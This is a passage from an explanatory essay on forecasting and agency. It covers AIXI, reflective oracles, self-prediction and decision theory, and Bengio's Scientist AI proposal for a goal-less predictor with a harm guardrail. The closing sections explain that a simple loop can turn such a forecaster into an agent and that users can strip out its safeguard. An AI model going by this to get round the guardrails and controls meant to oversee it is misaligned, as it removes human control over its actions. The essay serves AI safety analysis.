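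The square brackets contain the goal, the total reward still to come. The alternating "max" and Σ signs are the planner. Each Σ averages over what might happen next, and each "max" picks the best action given what AIXI will have observed by then. AIXI works backwards from the last round, as the advertising company could.

Suppose one round is left, and only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen. One is 10 bits long and the other 12, so the shorter one has four times the weight, which gives it an 80% chance of being right. If the shorter program is right, a red button brings a reward of 1 and a green button brings nothing. If the longer one is right, red brings nothing and green brings 10. Red is worth 0.8 on average and green is worth 2, so AIXI presses green.

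Solomonoff's forecaster predicts a sequence that it can't affect. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes AIXI as extending this kind of prediction to agents that act. The programs in AIXI's forecaster take its actions as inputs, so they give forecasts for whole plans. AIXI learns from the results of its actions but never treats the actions as evidence. It therefore avoids the mistake of the agent that expected a prize in whichever box it opened.

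Nobody can run AIXI. A computer can get closer to AIXI's choices with more computing time, but it would need unlimited time to match them. Simplified versions work on small problems. Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and Kuhn's three-card poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

### Where the argument succeeds

Given a perfect plan forecaster, the argument holds if the game is finite, the planner knows the payoffs, there is enough time to compute, and the opponent's strategy doesn't depend on the forecaster's reasoning. The opponent can still react to every move, as tit-for-tat does. A planner who knows tit-for-tat's rule can find the best plan for 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma by working backwards. In round 100, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3. Defecting in round 99 would earn 5 + 1 = 6 points over the last two rounds, while cooperating earns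 3 + 5 = 8. Similar comparisons favour cooperating in every earlier round, which gives the 302-point plan mentioned earlier.

Tit-for-tat follows the same rule whoever it plays, so the planner can predict its reactions first and then search for the best plan. But Moriarty's choice depends on what he thinks Holmes will decide, so Holmes needs the result of his own search to finish his forecast, and he needs the forecast to finish the search.

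### Two AIXIs in one world

Two AIXIs playing each other have this problem in an extreme form. Each considers every program an ordinary computer could run, but AIXI isn't such a program, so neither one's hypotheses include its opponent. Both therefore lack the "grain of truth" that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why adding the missing opponent to the list doesn't solve the problem. If player 2 adds player 1's strategy to her list, her beliefs change, and her best strategy may too. Her new strategy may then be missing from player 1's list. If he adds it, his best strategy may change, and so on. They need lists that already contain the best strategies of players who hold beliefs about those lists.

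Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example of such a list for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every strategy on it cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, then always defects. A player who expects her opponent to use one of these strategies does best to cooperate until she thinks the opponent is likely enough to defect soon, then always defect. That strategy is also on the list. But if we add tit-for-tat, the best strategy may no longer be on the list.

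They constructed a much larger list using the reflective oracle, the imaginary device that Wyeth and colleagues later also used. A program can ask the oracle whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with probability above p. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it can answer at random.

A program can query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above 50%, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle can answer by tossing a fair coin. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer breaks the rules. The box with the red and green lights could defeat any forecaster who had to announce a probability, because it responded predictably to 50%. This program receives only a random yes or no, so its behaviour is random too.

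With a reflective oracle, the list can contain the best strategies of players who reason about the list. Leike and colleagues proved that such players can reach a Nash equilibrium, so players can in principle predict each other without contradiction.

However, consistent predictions don't always determine what the players should do. If the two drivers on the narrow road consult the same oracle, it could predict that both will keep left or that both will keep right, and either prediction would be consistent. The two predictions are equally accurate, but each driver's best response depends on which one the oracle gives.

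Players can also forecast well and play badly if they have to learn the rules. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players, Even and Odd, repeatedly play matching pennies without knowing the rules. Even keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while Odd always shows heads, so Even wins two rounds in three. Even could win every round by always showing heads, and Odd could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each started out nearly certain that if it abandoned its routine, it would never win again. Their forecasts of how their routines will do become accurate, but because neither tries an alternative, they never find out that they are wrong about the alternatives.

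The players can avoid this trap with Thompson sampling. Each player picks a theory of the world at random, according to how likely it currently seems, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the players experiment enough to learn, and their play approaches an equilibrium. A perfect forecaster of plans wouldn't need to experiment, but a forecaster that learns from experience needs someone to decide what to try. That decision can be dangerous if a single bad move does permanent damage.

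### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI never forecasts its own next move. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent should forecast its own moves, because other agents are forecasting them and it can't model those agents properly if it leaves itself out. Their "embedded" agents predict both what they will see and what they will do. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy.

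Self-prediction can change which move looks best. Suppose two copies of the same AI play one round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma. If one expects the other to make the same choice, its calculation is much like Max's when Iris committed to cooperating only if she predicted that he would. Cooperating looks better if the chance of a match is above about 71%. But Iris acted on a prediction of Max's choice, whereas neither copy responds to the other.

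This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would most like to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory doesn't allow it, because neither copy's choice affects the other's. If the copy will cooperate with a fixed probability c, defecting earns 1 + 4c points on average and cooperating earns 3c, so defecting is better whatever the value of c.

Better forecasts can't settle this disagreement. Both sides can agree that the copies will almost certainly make the same choice and that neither choice causes the other, but they disagree about which fact should guide the decision. A perfect forecaster could tell the client what cooperating would be evidence of and what it would cause, but the client would still have to decide which answer to act on.

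Meulemans and colleagues' agents use the evidential rule. Treating its own choice as evidence misled the agent that expected a prize in every box, because choice and prize were linked only while the expert was choosing. Two copies' choices remain linked because the copies run the same program. The disagreement disappears if one designer chooses the program for both copies, because the designer's choice then causes both moves. A cooperative program earns each copy 3 points instead of 1.

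These agents favor short programs, so they have reason to expect others to resemble them. A world in which the same long program runs twice takes fewer bits to describe than a world with two unrelated long programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their most general agent always starts out believing that some such connection exists. As an alternative to reflective oracles, they also construct a predictor that can reason consistently about worlds whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

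If these agents have a grain of truth, they end up playing almost the best response to their beliefs about how similar they are, though those beliefs may be wrong. Meulemans and colleagues need further conditions to show that the agents approach an equilibrium based on how similar they really are.

### Can a person forecast her own choice?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can assign a probability to taking an option while she is still deciding whether to take it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi say she can't. Their argument, which Rabinowicz (2002) discusses in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, assumes that probabilities are tied to the bets a person would accept.

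Suppose a customer slightly prefers tea to coffee. Someone offers her a bet that costs 1 franc and pays 10 if she orders coffee. She takes the bet and orders coffee. She accepted in order to gain 9 francs, so her acceptance doesn't show that she had thought she was likely to order coffee. If probabilities have to correspond to betting odds, she has no probabilities for her own options. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, concludes that we should not allow such probabilities.

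Joyce and Hájek hold that people can assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating, according to *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019). In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the betting argument and several others against this position, and suggests uses for such probabilities. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) replies that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view he opposes.

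The betting argument seems weak because bets are a poor way to measure some probabilities. As Aumann and Dreze pointed out, an airline that bets on a rival's entry can make that entry more likely, but we wouldn't conclude that the airline can't forecast what its rival will do.

Levi and Spohn's view is more persuasive as a claim about what a chooser needs. The customer can compare tea with coffee without estimating how likely she is to order either. Certainty about her own choice could even prevent the comparison if she uses the evidential rule, which relies on the probability of an outcome given an action. That is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. If an agent is certain that it will defect, its calculation for cooperating is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

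Predicting one's later choices is different, because a plan's results depend on how well it is carried out. In the wholesale business simulation, models rarely followed their own notes to order more stock, so a forecast that assumed they would would usually have been wrong.

### Scientist AI and the question loop

If an agent is a forecaster combined with a goal and a search, leaving out the goal might make a powerful AI system safer. Bengio and colleagues based their 2025 proposal for a "Scientist AI" on this idea. One part of the system would generate theories of cause and effect that might explain its data. The other part would use these theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question.

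According to the Scientist AI proposal, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could only output probabilities, and it would have no goals and no memory between questions. Its training would reward it for explaining a fixed set of data, not for the effects of its answers. It would distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that it could learn from people's statements without imitating them.

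The main objection is that a simple program could turn this forecaster into an agent. The program would query it for an action that achieves some goal, carry out that action, add the results to the next query and repeat. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, says that enough intelligence can trivially lead to the other two ingredients. *The Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the organisation where Bengio is developing the system, acknowledges that surrounding software can easily give goals to a language model that has none.

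Bengio and colleagues themselves point out that such a loop would create an agent. They propose a guardrail in which another copy of Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an answer or action will cause harm, and the system would block it if the estimate was too high. They also call for security measures, laws and treaties, because someone who builds their own loop could leave out the guardrail.

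They give separate reasons why the forecaster is unlikely to develop goals by itself. A theory that contained a hidden agenda would take more bits to describe, and ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely before considering any data. It would also tend to explain the data less well, because pursuing the agenda would use some of the system's limited computing power.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a predictor could cause the kinds of harm they consider only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way, usually across many questions. They argue that very few possible predictors would do this, and that training wouldn't favour those predictors because it never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. If training doesn't favour them by accident either, the probability of ending up with a dangerous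 predictor is provably small.

The result applies to a design that nobody has fully specified, and it depends on assumptions that need testing. It also covers only the predictor. Any goals and choices go into separate software that people can inspect, and the paper doesn't try to prove that agents built this way are safe. Bengio went further, telling the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt this would work so well in practice.

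A predictor can't make every choice by aiming for accuracy. The newspaper that forecasts bank runs, for example, had three accurate announcements to choose from. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen if the answer had no influence on the world. That removes the choice, but the forecast can then be wrong once depositors read it. In the 2026 version, the predictor can estimate the effect of each possible announcement. The surrounding software then chooses among the accurate ones by explicit rules, so whoever writes those rules decides whether the newspaper's forecast leads to calm or panic.

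### Able to plan, but not inclined to act

Scientist AI would lack the inclination to act, but not necessarily the ability to plan. If it could correctly answer the 31 questions about the company's advertising, it would have found the best plan. But it would have no goal of selling anything, and it wouldn't buy any advertisements. A less capable forecaster might be able to evaluate any plan it receives but not find a good one, so it would also lack part of the ability to plan.

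These two forecasters need different additions to become agents. The one that can only evaluate plans needs a good search program, because trying every plan could take far too long. The one that can answer questions about the best plan needs only a goal and a simple loop that carries out its answers. A user can therefore easily undo a safeguard that relies on the system's lack of goals, even if the training works exactly as Bengio and colleagues intend.
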